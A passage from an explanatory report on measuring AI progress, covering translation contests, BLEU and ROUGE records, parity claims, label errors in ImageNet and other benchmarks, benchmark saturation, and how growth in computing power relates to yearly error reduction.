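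MOSS may have had an advantage, because the researchers used it to write the first draft of the answer key. Language experts then corrected the draft, but any errors they missed would count in MOSS's favour. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash, a general model, had error rates between 27% and 36% in the same five languages and 132% in Thai. Error rates also rose sharply with more speakers. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash had 39% with two people talking and 111% with seven or more. The test dates from October 2026, so it will be some time before anyone can calculate a yearly rate of improvement.

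## Machine translation and summarisation

Unlike transcripts, translations and summaries have no single correct version, so researchers score them by overlap with a human reference (BLEU or ROUGE) or ask people to rate them.

Neither automatic scores nor human ratings of translations work like an accuracy percentage. Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues (2026), in *Last Translation Benchmark*, contrast translation with image classification, where a system can reach the natural ceiling of 100% accuracy. One version of COMET, an automatic measure trained on human ratings, scores most translations between 60% and 80%. Human raters nominally use the whole range from 0 to 100, but one group may be much stricter than another, so their scores can't be compared across studies. To compare a new system with an old one, people have to rate both again, side by side.

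### The yearly contest

Translation has a yearly contest, WMT, which started as a workshop in 2006 and is now a conference. Its main task used to cover only news and now covers many kinds of text (WMT, 2026). *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes the twentieth edition, which had 60 systems. Participants submitted 36 of them, and the organisers added the other 24, mostly large language models (general text-generating systems such as OpenAI's GPT-4.1).

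The organisers collect new texts each year because older ones, along with their translations, may be in a system's training data. The English texts for 2025 included opinion columns from February, posts from the social network Mastodon, a piece of fan fiction from April, and YouTube clips transcribed by Whisper. The paper is subtitled "Time to Stop Evaluating on Easy Test Sets", and for news, posts and clips the organisers kept the items that a model, using only the source text, estimated would be hardest to translate.

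For most language pairs, raters mark each error as minor or major and then give the passage a score from 0 to 100. For English to Korean and Japanese to Chinese, the organisers instead calculate the score from the number and severity of the errors, so even the best translations have negative scores. The organisers then use significance tests to group systems whose ratings are too close to tell apart.

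This procedure is designed to rank one year's systems, and its scores can't measure change between years. For example, according to figures in Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026), *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, the contest's raters gave the best machine 90.5 and the human translation 89.1 on a sample of the 2024 English to Russian test. In 2025 the best machine got 83.4 and the human translation 70.5. The texts, the raters and the translators had all changed, so the drops of 7 points for machines and 19 for professional translators don't show that either got worse.

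### BLEU on a fixed test

Keeping the test the same and scoring it with a program only partly solves these problems. *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores* (Post, 2018) showed that researchers using the same test set often calculated their scores differently, because they had split the human reference into words and tidied it in their own ways before scoring. For the same translations, common settings gave scores that differed by up to 1.8 points. Post released a program, SacreBLEU, that does this processing itself and prints the settings next to the score.

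*Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* (Marie, Fujita and Rubino, 2021) reviewed 769 papers from 2010 to 2020. Nearly all of them used BLEU, and about three quarters used no other measure, although researchers had proposed more than 100 alternatives. Many papers compared their scores with ones copied from earlier work, often without any assurance that the settings matched.

The best-known fixed test is the English-to-German news text from WMT's 2014 contest. Each score below comes from the paper that introduced the system, except the first, which is the contest winner's score as quoted in later papers.

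| Year | System | BLEU | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2014 | Best contest entry | 20.7 | |
| 2015 | Stanford, neural network | 23.0 | 2.3 |
| 2016 | Google's neural system | 26.3 | 3.3 |
| 2017 | Google's Transformer | 28.4 | 2.1 |
| 2018 | Facebook and Google, extra data | 35.0 | 6.6 |
| 2021 | Takase and Kiyono, extra data | 35.1 | 0.1 |

The gains from 2014 to 2017 look fairly regular, averaging 2.6 points a year. But Post found differences between scoring settings that are nearly as large as a year's gain, so the regularity may be partly luck. Most of the 6.6-point gain in 2018 came from additional training data. The 2018 team machine-translated ordinary German text into English and trained on the resulting pairs, hundreds of millions of sentences in all. The best system without such data scored 29.3 that year, a gain of only 0.9. After 2018 the record hardly moved. The 2018 team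 also reported a score of 33.8 for its record translations under SacreBLEU's settings, so changing the scoring program altered the result by more than the next three years of research did.

### Microsoft's parity claim and the re-tests

In March 2018 a Microsoft team announced that its system matched human translators on Chinese to English news. *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018) defines parity as no statistically significant difference between people's ratings of machine and human translations. Bilingual crowd workers scored each translation from 0 to 100 against its Chinese source sentence, taken from the 2017 test set of the WMT translation contest. Microsoft's best system and a set of newly commissioned human translations both averaged about 69, while the contest's own human reference translations averaged about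 62.

The test was careful by the standards of the time, and these raters couldn't tell the two apart on these sentences. Two groups then repeated the test under different conditions.

Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, asked professional translators whether Microsoft's translations or the human ones were better. Some translators saw single sentences and others saw whole articles. They judged adequacy, or meaning, against the Chinese source, and fluency from the English alone.

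| What raters judged | Preferred machine | Tie | Preferred human |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adequacy, single sentences | 50% | 9% | 41% |
| Adequacy, whole articles | 37% | 11% | 52% |
| Fluency, single sentences | 32% | 17% | 51% |
| Fluency, whole articles | 22% | 29% | 50% |

Each row rests on about 200 judgements. The difference in adequacy on single sentences isn't significant, which agrees with Microsoft's result. On whole articles, raters significantly preferred the human version, because some errors only show up there, such as a name that the system translates two different ways. The human translations were also significantly more fluent, even when judged one sentence at a time.

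Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018) found in *Attaining the Unattainable?* that half of the "Chinese" source articles had been written in English and translated into Chinese by human translators for the contest. Translated text tends to be simpler and closer to the original language, which makes it easier to translate back. They had people rank the human, Microsoft and Google translations with neighbouring sentences in view. The human version was significantly better than Microsoft's on articles originally written in Chinese, but there was no significant difference on those originally written in English. Professional translators also saw a wider gap between human and machine translations than non-experts did.

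So the parity claim held when raters who weren't translators judged isolated sentences, half of them unusually easy. WMT has since adopted most of the critics' conditions. In 2025 all its source texts were originally written in the source language, and raters saw passages in the context of the document.

### Language models in the contest

Under these stricter conditions, machines now often beat the human translations. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2024) report in *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a general language model not built specifically for translation, won nine language pairs. The human translations were in the winning group for seven of 11 pairs.

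In 2025 Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro matched or beat every other machine translation system in 14 of 16 language pairs. In nine of those 14 it also matched or beat the human translation. The organisers count ten, apparently because they include English to Italian, which had no human translation. Human translations were in the winning group for six of the 15 pairs that had them.

| From English into | Human translation | Best machine |
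| --- | --- | --- |
| Czech | 84.5 | 88.7 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| Russian | 70.5 | 83.4 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| Chinese | 82.1 | 88.4 (Algharb) |
| Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| Egyptian Arabic | 78.5 | 77.0 (GPT-4.1) |
| Maasai | 9.6 | 9.8 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |

General models didn't win everywhere. Algharb, which won on Chinese, is a fairly small language model that its team had retrained for translation.

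The drop from seven of 11 to six of 15 doesn't establish a yearly trend of people losing ground, because the language pairs changed and so did the agencies that supplied the human translations. Those translations are also weaker than "professional translator" suggests. The 2025 organisers note that they don't get the editing that published books or sworn documents do. One of the organisers, Tom Kocmi, told the translation-industry outlet Slator that the translators work under time pressure, get tired and may not start from a machine's draft, and that claims of human parity are unreliable.

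Matching the human score doesn't always mean a machine translation is good. In Maasai, Gemini scored slightly higher than the human translation, but both scored below 10 out of 100, and the organisers call the machine output largely unusable. Systems often answered in Swahili, an unrelated language that many Maasai speakers also know. The human score is so low that the human translation or the ratings were probably also flawed. In Egyptian Arabic, many systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic instead of the dialect, and Gemini scored only 60.6.

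Speech was the hardest material in 2025, probably because the transcripts contained errors. Literary text scored highest, but the organisers had too few stories to pick out the hard ones, and a method that counts errors may miss a dull style. Researchers also sent in special tests for particular weaknesses:

- Russian translations still copied English word order and rendered set phrases word for word.
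- In Russian and Serbian, most systems assumed that the writer of a product review was a man.
- Icelandic sports terms caused considerable trouble.
- Misspelt and slangy Reddit posts produced very uneven results, including from systems that did well on the main test.

### How much depends on the raters

The contest's ratings are also quite rough. Popov and colleagues, most of whom work at the Russian technology company Yandex, had 13 professional translators re-rate part of the 2024 English-to-Russian test. The translators rated 3,976 passages in all, drawn from seven machine translations and the human one. A second group of raters used almost the same method as the contest but had to meet stricter language requirements than the contest's raters.

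| Raters | Median time per passage | Errors found per passage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| WMT 2024 | 34 seconds | 0.65 |
| Second group, WMT's method | 2.5 minutes | 3.34 |
| Professional translators, new method | 6.3 minutes | 4.66 |

The professionals found seven times as many errors in the same translations. Most of the difference comes from who did the rating and how long they took, since the second group found five times as many errors as the contest's raters with nearly the same instructions. At the ImageNet competition's average pace, the winning error rate took about five and a half years to fall by a factor of seven. A translation error rate can therefore change more with the choice of raters than with several years of research.

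The ranking changed as well. The contest's scores separated the eight versions into only two groups, while the professionals' scores separated them into seven. The human translation came third in the contest's scores, and the professionals put it first by a hair, at 83.94 against 83.87 for Dubformer, a system from an automated-dubbing company. When Popov and colleagues calculated a score from the errors alone, Dubformer was clearly ahead. They think the best machines may have passed human translators in accuracy but still write less naturally, which a single score hides. (Yandex's own system was one of the seven, and it came fifth in both rankings.)

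A smaller check on the 2025 results, in which a researcher re-rated 40 English to Serbian documents, supports this. The contest's raters had marked 19% of the words in the human translation as errors, while the researcher marked 8%. For a system from the University of Amsterdam, the share fell from 77% to 15%. Some raters had marked every word as wrong because the system used the Latin alphabet instead of the Cyrillic one that the task required, though Serbian speakers read both. Gemini still scored better than the human translation in the new rating, so the top of the ranking is more trustworthy than the scores.

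### Results from 2026

WMT moved to comparing systems side by side for its 2026 contest. Machine Translate's *WMT26*, a conference programme, lists the findings under the subtitle "Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale". Side-by-side ratings should rank systems more reliably within a year, but they don't connect one year's results to the next. The programme also shows where researchers still expect failures, with tests for Korean games, legal terms in the varieties of German, gender bias in translations of Turkish job titles, and models that refuse to translate.

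Many of the 2026 scores come from language models acting as judges, which now agree with human ratings more closely than the older automatic measures do. *Hy-MT3* (2026), from Tencent's translation team, lists how closely each measure agreed with the human ratings from WMT's 2026 contest, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Tencent's judge, which looks for specific errors, scored 0.83, as did Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash with a simpler set-up. BLEU scored 0.73 and COMET 0.74. COMET was a clear improvement on BLEU a few years ago, but it has almost no advantage on this test. *North Small Translate* (2026), from the company Cohere, likewise found that trained measures like COMET no longer track human ratings well.

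*Hy-MT3* also gives judges' scores for current systems on 20 language pairs from the 2026 test. One column averages the scores of two judges, a DeepSeek model and a model from Alibaba's Qwen family. The other gives the scores of an open model from OpenAI.

| System | DeepSeek and Qwen as judges | OpenAI model as judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 92.6 | 83.5 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 91.3 | 83.5 |
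| GPT-6.1 Sol | 89.5 | 81.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 89.2 | 81.3 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.1 | 79.2 |
| Hy-MT3 (Tencent) | 85.6 | 81.1 |
| Microsoft Translator | 66.5 | 67.0 |

The gap between general models and an ordinary translation service is large under both judges, but the order near the top is much less certain. DeepSeek's model ranked first when it was the judge, which looks suspicious, although it also tied for first when OpenAI's model was the judge.

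The 2025 contest gives a better reason for caution. Shy-hunyuan-MT, a system built on an earlier Tencent model, ranked first on the automatic measures in every language pair but one. Human raters placed it joint fifth for Estonian and between eighth and twelfth for Japanese. Its developers had used automatic scores as the reward in training, so it was optimised for measures much like the ones used to rank it.

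Human scores also vary widely. Tencent had ten annotators score the same 651 translations between Chinese and English, and their scores for a given translation typically differed from the average by about 16 points. Human translations are also hard to rank. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) gives an unofficial ranking of the 2026 entries by a language model. Machine drafts corrected by people had the best average rank, 1.3, while translations people wrote from scratch averaged 13.3. The corrected drafts may be better, or the language model may rank text higher when it stays close to the source. The researchers say they can't separate the two explanations without human ratings.

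### ROUGE records for summaries

Summarisation has no contest as central as WMT, so its record consists mostly of ROUGE scores on fixed test sets. Two of the best-known sets contain scientific papers, one from the online repository arXiv and the other from PubMed, a database of biomedical research. A system reads the body of a paper and writes a summary, and the reference is the author's own abstract. These are ROUGE-1 scores, which count shared single words:

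| Year | System | arXiv papers | PubMed papers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2018 | First system, from the test sets' creators | 35.8 | 38.9 |
| 2020 | BigBird (Google) | 46.6 | 46.3 |
| 2021 | LongT5 (Google) | 48.4 | 50.2 |
| 2022 | Top-down transformer (Salesforce) | 51.0 | 51.1 |

The score rose by 15.2 points on the arXiv papers and 12.1 on the PubMed papers in four years. The gains slowed from 5.4 points a year to 2.2 on arXiv, and from 3.7 to 2.4 on PubMed. As with translation, it isn't clear how much room for improvement remains. Xiao and Carenini (2019) gave a program access to the abstract and had it pick the sentences from the paper that matched it best. The program still scored only about 54 on the arXiv papers and 55 on the PubMed ones. A system that writes its own sentences can score higher, but 100 isn't a sensible target because it would mean reproducing the abstract.

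### When readers and ROUGE disagree

ROUGE rewards a system for resembling the reference, so its scores are only as good as the reference. For XSum, a popular set of BBC news articles, the reference is the article's opening sentence, which the creators removed from the text. That sentence often contains facts missing from the rest of the article, such as a person's first name or age. For *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020), Maynez, Narayan and colleagues had people check summaries of 500 of these articles. More than 70% of the machine summaries contained something the article didn't support, and so did about three quarters of the references. A system trained on such references learns to make up details. Maynez and colleagues also found that a model trained to judge whether one text follows from another was a better guide to faithfulness than ROUGE.

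The sharpest disagreement came with GPT-3, OpenAI's language model. Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022), in *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3*, compared three systems on recent CNN and BBC articles. GPT-3 got only an instruction to summarise. BRIO, which then held some of the best ROUGE scores, had trained on thousands of reference summaries, and T0 had trained on a mixture of language tasks. Readers saw all three summaries of each article and picked the best and the worst. They picked GPT-3's as the best more than half the time for both CNN and BBC articles, far more often than BRIO's or T0's.

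ROUGE gave the opposite result. On XSum, GPT-3 scored about 20 points below BRIO on ROUGE-1. A chart of ROUGE scores would therefore have shown a large decline even though readers saw a large improvement. Newer automatic measures, including some that don't use a reference summary, were also unreliable for GPT-3's summaries.

Poor reference summaries are part of the problem. Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, hired freelance writers to produce better ones, and readers rated the best language models' summaries about equal to the freelancers'. Like Microsoft's translation result, this is parity under one set of conditions, here short news articles.

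### Checking the facts instead

Researchers in 2025 and 2026 have relied less on ROUGE and more on checks of factual consistency, meaning whether the source supports everything in the summary. In one common method, a program splits the summary into separate claims and a language model compares each with the source. The share of claims, or of whole summaries, that fail is an error rate with a natural limit of zero, so in principle it could show a steady exponential trend.

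Since November 2023, Vectara, a company that sells search software, has published the share of each model's summaries that contain unsupported content. Its checker first found such content in 3.0% of the summaries by GPT-4, the best model on the list. By early 2025 the best model, one of Google's, was at 0.7%. Those figures imply that the error rate halved about every seven months, but Vectara changed its checker in between, and GPT-4's listed rate went from 3.0% to 1.8%. Starting from 1.8%, the halving time is closer to eleven months.

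In November 2025 Vectara also switched to longer and harder documents. GPT-5 produced faulty summaries 1.4% of the time on the old documents and more than 10% of the time on the new ones. The rate depends on the documents' length and subject and on how strict the checker is, so neither figure is GPT-5's true rate.

A low rate of factual errors doesn't make a summary good. A system that copied the first three sentences of every document would make almost none. Researchers therefore also check whether a summary includes the important points, which requires people, or models used in their place, to decide what is important.

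### Is there a yearly rate?

The BLEU series for translation and the ROUGE series for summarisation are both long enough to test for a steady yearly gain, and neither has one. The BLEU record jumped when the training data changed and then stopped rising, while the ROUGE gains slowed down. In both fields, human judgements came to disagree with the scores, so even a smooth curve wouldn't have measured quality.

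Translation has clearly improved. General models rose to the top of the translation contest within a few years, and individual developers can also measure gains on a fixed sample. Tencent reported omissions or additions in 21.2% of one model's translations of 5,000 real-world texts, and the next version cut that by 74%, to about 5.5%. But this is a single step between two products from one company, and the errors were counted by a language model.

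To measure a yearly rate properly, the same raters would have to score systems from many years on the same texts. Researchers could collect the old translations that WMT publishes, but these cover only old texts, which current models may have seen in training along with their translations. Researchers would therefore have to run the old systems again on new texts.

The *Last Translation Benchmark* may be a better starting point. It has 3,456 items in 109 languages, and each item comes with rules that a translation must satisfy. One item is an English sentence about two new nurses who share the men's 100 metres record. The Czech translation must not use the feminine word for "nurse", but all the leading systems used it. A system's score is the share of items on which it satisfies every rule, so 100% is a meaningful ceiling. Zouhar and colleagues accepted an item only if at least eight of ten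 machine translations failed it, so systems start with a very high error rate by design, and the first gains may be unusually fast. The first version contains items from before September 2026, and they plan to keep adding more, so a trend would have to be measured on a single version.

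## Benchmark saturation

A benchmark is saturated when its top scores are too close to the ceiling to separate good systems from better ones. More than a third of the score histories that Ott and colleagues sorted by shape levelled off early, and the records on ImageNet, Switchboard and the 2014 translation test levelled off later. A slowdown in the technology is only one of four things that can flatten a record curve.

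### Why records stop improving

The most familiar cause of saturation is the 100% limit on accuracy, which makes gains shrink even when the error rate falls by the same percentage each year. Plotting the error rate on a logarithmic scale corrects for this, but chance can still hide the differences between systems that make very few mistakes. The best MNIST result is about 20 mistakes, so a score can't reliably show that a new system makes 20% fewer.

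Wrong or ambiguous labels create an error floor. Even a system that always answers correctly loses points where the answer key is wrong, so measured error rates approach that floor instead of zero as systems improve. Researchers can identify this cause of saturation by relabelling the test.

Scores may also level off because researchers stop working on a test, as speech researchers partly did with telephone calls after 2004. Running a recent system on the old test shows whether this is the cause.

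Finally, progress in the technology may really have slowed. In that case, the newest systems should also show little gain on other tests of the same skill, including ones with clean labels and plenty of room for improvement.

### A worked example of an error floor

Suppose the true error rate on a benchmark starts at 10% and falls by 30% every year, a steady exponential trend. Also suppose that another 2% of the items have wrong labels that no system ever matches.

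| Year | True error | Measured error | Apparent yearly reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10% | 12% | |
| 1 | 7.0% | 9.0% | 25% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 6.9% | 23% |
| 3 | 3.4% | 5.4% | 21% |
| 4 | 2.4% | 4.4% | 19% |
| 5 | 1.7% | 3.7% | 16% |

The true error is still falling at the same rate, but the apparent rate of progress has dropped by a third. By year 10, the true error is below 0.3%, while the measured error is 2.3% and falling by only 5% a year.

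In principle, the floor can be calculated from the scores. If $m_0$, $m_1$ and $m_2$ are three measured error rates at equal intervals, and the true error falls exponentially, the floor is

$$f = \frac{m_0 m_2 - m_1^2}{m_0 + m_2 - 2m_1}$$

The first three scores in the table give exactly 2%, but the formula would give 3% if the third score were 7.0% instead of 6.9%, and 0.75% if it were 6.8%. A tenth of a point is ten items on a test of 10,000. The formula also assumes a steady trend, which is in doubt. Having people check the labels is much safer.

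### How many ImageNet labels are wrong?

Several groups have checked the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs, and their estimates range from 6% to 20%.

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) give the lowest estimate of label errors in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*. They used a program that compares a model's predictions with the labels and flags the labels most likely to be wrong. Five crowd workers then looked at each of the 5,440 flagged photographs and confirmed problems with 2,916, or 5.8% of the whole set. This is a lower bound because the workers didn't see the other photographs. Experts checked a sample of those and found problems with 16%, so Northcutt and colleagues put the true figure nearer 20%.

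In about half of that 20%, the original label is correct but the photograph also shows something from another category. Without these photographs, the experts' results imply that roughly 9% of the labels are wrong. Two other studies found similar rates. In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) had six image models propose labels and asked five people to judge each proposal. For 10% of the photographs, the original label was not among those accepted. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) trained seven annotators to relabel the whole set. They found that 8.3% of the photographs had a wrong label and 3.8% showed nothing from any of the 1,000 categories, about 12% in total.

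If no system ever reproduced a wrong label, the top-1 error on ImageNet could hardly fall below 9% to 12%. The record error is 9.0%, at the bottom of that range, so the limit must be less strict than the one in the worked example.

### Systems that learn the mistakes

Systems can get below the error floor because the training photographs were labelled in the same way as the test photographs and contain the same kinds of mistakes, so a system can learn the labellers' habits. For example, photographs labelled "desktop computer" usually also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, which are categories too. Beyer and colleagues calculate that a system choosing at random among the valid labels would match the original label for 30% of these photographs. Two leading systems matched it for 71%.

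The same happens with labels that are wrong. The specialised model EVA-02 scores 91.33% on the old labels and 91.38% on the new ones from Volkov and colleagues. Their breakdown implies that, where the old label is wrong, EVA-02 repeats it at least 33% of the time and gives a correct label 34% of the time. Some of these repeated errors probably involve classes that look alike, such as two snake species, which a labeller and a model would be equally likely to confuse.

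OpenAI's GPT-5.4, a general model from 2026, gives a correct answer for 44% of the same photographs. Over the whole set, the new labels raise its score from 72.5% to 77.6%, which is still 14 points below EVA-02, a specialised model.

Northcutt and colleagues found a stronger version of this effect. They ranked 34 models on the photographs where crowd workers had agreed on a label different from the original. NASNet, a large network, came first on the original labels and 29th on the corrected ones, while the small ResNet-18 went from last to first. Part of this reversal probably comes from how they chose the photographs, because the program that flagged them relied on ResNet-50, a close relative of ResNet-18, and the corrected label was the one the program had suggested. Over the full test set, correcting the labels barely changed the ranking.

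Some of the recent rise in the ImageNet trend line therefore comes from models getting better at predicting the old labels rather than at recognising what is in the images. Beyer and colleagues compared scores on the old and new labels for a range of models. Each point gained on the old labels came with 0.86 points on the new ones among the less accurate half of the models, but only 0.51 among the more accurate half.

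Their scores for three well-known systems show what this does to the yearly rate:

| Period | Systems | Yearly error cut, old labels | Yearly error cut, new labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2012 to 2015 | AlexNet to ResNet-152 | 21% | 26% |
| 2015 to 2019 | ResNet-152 to Noisy Student | 15% | 11% |

In the worked example, a floor made steady progress look like a slowdown, but here the better labels make the slowdown larger. The old labels understated early progress because they marked some correct answers as wrong, and overstated later progress because systems learned to reproduce their quirks. So correcting the labels doesn't make progress on ImageNet look like a steady exponential. However, the new labels also contain mistakes, and a comparison of three systems gives only rough rates.

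### Label errors on other tests

Northcutt and colleagues checked ten test sets and estimated that an average of at least 3.3% of labels are wrong. The estimates range from 0.15% for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to 10% for QuickDraw, a set of quick sketches.

Even the 15 doubtful labels among MNIST's 10,000 digits matter, because the best systems misread only 21 digits. If no system matched those labels, the records at five-year intervals would contain about 60, 25, 24, 8 and 6 real mistakes. Doubtful labels may account for most of the errors left today, but they can't explain the pause between the second and third records, when about 25 real mistakes remained.

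None of the ten sets tests transcription, translation or summarisation. The nearest equivalent for speech is Switchboard, where mistakes in the reference transcripts also inflated the measured error.

### Have researchers over-tuned their systems?

Over-tuning is another reason, besides wrong labels, to distrust a long-running benchmark. Researchers have spent years choosing between versions of their systems by comparing scores on the same photographs, so some of the gains may not carry over to new photographs. That would make a curve of record scores look too good.

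Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested for it in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by building a second test set of 10,000 photographs. They took these photographs from the same website as the originals, from a similar period, and gave crowd workers the same labelling instructions. They then ran old and new systems on both sets.

| System | Original test | New test | Drop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
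| AlexNet (2012) | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 points |
| ResNet-152 (2015) | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 points |
| PNASNet (2018) | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 points |

The ranking hardly changed. AlexNet was 64th on both tests, and PNASNet went from first to third. Later systems lost less accuracy than earlier ones, although over-tuning should hurt them most because they come from more rounds of selection. Each point gained on the original test corresponded to 1.1 points on the new one. The researchers did the same with CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories, where each point corresponded to 1.7.

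This is good evidence against over-tuning to particular photographs. It is compatible with the 0.51 points from the relabelling study, despite the apparent conflict. Recht and colleagues copied the original labelling procedure, so a system that had learned the labellers' habits would benefit on both tests. Also, the best system they tested scored 82.9% on the original test, while the relabelling study included single models scoring up to 88.4%, and gains carried over least near the top of that range.

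The cause of the drop is less clear. Recht and colleagues attribute it to slightly harder photographs, and they could recover the original scores almost exactly by keeping only the easiest ones. Beyer and colleagues cite a later study that traces the drop to a statistical bias in how the new photographs were selected. Volkov and colleagues estimate that at least 436 of the 10,000 new photographs have wrong labels, beyond the errors their method would lead them to expect, which could explain up to four of the 11 points. However, their estimate assumes that when two models agree, they are wrong equally often on both sets, which would not hold if the new photographs were harder.

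A yearly rate of improvement carries over from one test to the other less well than a ranking of models does. From AlexNet to PNASNet, errors fell by 14% a year on the original photographs and by 11% a year on the new ones, which are halving times of 4.5 and 5.9 years. The new test starts from a higher error rate, so its larger gain in percentage points is a smaller proportional cut in errors. Accuracy levels carry over even less well, and PNASNet's top-5 accuracy is 96% on the original photographs but 90% on the new ones, a drop that Recht and colleagues equate with about five years of progress.

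### Tests that last for months

Newer benchmarks saturate faster, according to Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026), a chapter of that year's AI Index, which says that tests "intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months". The example beside that sentence, Humanity's Last Exam, is weak evidence, because the best score on this set of very hard academic questions rose by 30 points in a year but reached only 38.3%. The body of the chapter makes a weaker claim, that harder tests remain useful for "a few years".

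Other tests in the chapter support the stronger wording better. On Cybench, a set of 40 computer-security tasks, the share that systems solved without guidance rose from 15% in 2024 to 93%. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, the best score at the end of 2025 was 31.3%. By September 2026 the best score on a revised version was 97.6%, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), and Epoch AI, which runs the test, declared the tier saturated 14 months after its launch.

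The chapter also reports "invalid question rates" from 2% to 42% on nine widely used benchmarks. The figures come from *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025), which used statistics to pick the 50 most suspicious questions on each benchmark and had experts check them. They therefore don't describe whole tests and can't be read as error floors. They are almost certainly counts rather than percentages, because any number of questions out of 50 gives an even percentage, and the AI Index's chart includes 9%, 23% and 31%. The 42 for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, would then mean 42 questions out of 50, or 84%, which matches the highest rate the paper reports.

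The share of invalid questions in GSM8K as a whole depends on what counts as invalid. An earlier check found that 88 of 997 questions (9%) were ambiguous or had a wrong reference answer. Truong and colleagues also count questions where the grading program rejects a correct answer, such as "$7.00" when it expects "$7", and by that definition about 30% of the first 100 questions were invalid.

Errors like these matter most when scores are close to the maximum. The corrections to GSM8K moved DeepSeek-R1 from the third-lowest score among the models compared to the second-highest. On ImageNet, where the models still differed by many points, correcting the labels barely changed the overall ranking.

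### When a harder test replaces an old one

The AI Index has mostly stopped tracking image, speech, translation and summarisation benchmarks. In the 2026 chapter, ImageNet appears as one line on a chart of top-5 accuracy as a percentage of a human baseline. If that baseline is the usual 5.1% error, a perfect system would reach only 105%. Cutting the error from 2.25% to 0.98% took more than four years and would move the line from 103.0% to 104.3%, a barely visible change.

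The chapter has no data series for speech transcription, translation or summarisation, although Stanford HAI's web page for it lists speech among the subjects. Summarising appears only as one type of question in a test on credit agreements. The chapter instead covers mathematics, coding, law, finance, robotics and AI agents. This makes sense for a yearly survey of what is new, but readers can't use it to check whether an old trend has continued.

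Replacing a saturated benchmark with a harder one makes the differences between systems visible again. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, was followed in 2024 by the harder MMLU-Pro, which offers ten possible answers per question. GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo were 1 percentage point apart on MMLU and 9 points apart on MMLU-Pro. But by early 2026 the top 15 models on MMLU-Pro all scored between 87% and 91.2%, so it too was nearing saturation.

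However, scores from the old and new tests don't form one continuous series. Scores on MMLU-Pro are typically 16% to 33% lower than on MMLU, and the drop varies too much between models for adding a constant to convert one series into the other. The reliable way to connect two tests is to run the same systems on both, as Recht and colleagues did with ImageNet. Forecasters can also place several tests on one scale if enough systems have been run on more than one of them. Running old systems on a new test requires that they still be available, and Volkov and colleagues warn that companies may change or withdraw general models such as GPT-5.4 before anyone can run them on next year's test.

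Short series also give poor estimates of a yearly rate. If errors halve every three years on average, with random shocks of about 20% a year, two years of data are compatible with halving times from 1.9 to almost eight years. Ten years of data would narrow that range considerably. Scores on a test that saturates within two years can therefore show that progress was fast, but not that the rate was steady.

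The choice of new tests also adds a bias. Researchers design them to be hard for current systems, as with the *Last Translation Benchmark*, and drop them when scores level off. Anyone who follows only the tests in current use therefore sees mostly the steep part of each curve, and could conclude at almost any date that AI is progressing rapidly.

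## Computing power, research effort and the pace of gains

Errors fall because researchers train bigger systems on more data and find better methods. For errors to fall by the same proportion every year, some of those inputs have to keep growing at a steady rate. Wrong labels in a benchmark and fading interest in it can flatten the curve of best results, but they don't explain why that curve would be a steady exponential.

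### From computing power to a yearly rate

Suppose the error rate $E$ falls as a power of $C$, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a system:

$$E = A\,C^{-a}$$

If $C$ doubles every $d$ years, then $C = C_0\,2^{t/d}$, and substituting this into the first formula gives

$$E(t) = E_0\,2^{-at/d}$$

This is a steady exponential trend in which the error rate halves every $d/a$ years. With $a = 0.2$ and computing power that doubles every six months ($d = 0.5$), the error rate halves every 2.5 years.

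The trend is steady only because computing power grows so fast. Each halving of the error takes $2^{1/a}$ times as much computing as the one before, or 32 times as much when $a = 0.2$. At that rate, four halvings in ten years multiply the computing needed by about a million. The first might cut the error from 20% to 10%, and the fourth from 2.5% to 1.25%, so each halving removes fewer mistakes than the last.

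Computing grows partly because chips improve and partly because developers spend more. If a given sum buys twice as much computing every two years, roughly the historical pace, then doubling computing every six months requires spending to double every eight months. At that rate, the cost of a training run would rise from $1 million to $33 billion in ten years. If spending then levelled off, computing would double only every two years, and the error would take ten years to halve instead of 2.5.

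Growth in computing has changed pace before. Douglas and Verstyuk quote an estimate that the computing behind milestone AI systems doubled every 18 months until 2010 and every six months from then until 2022. With $a = 0.2$, errors would have halved every 7.5 years in the first period and every 2.5 years in the second.

### How fast errors fall with more data

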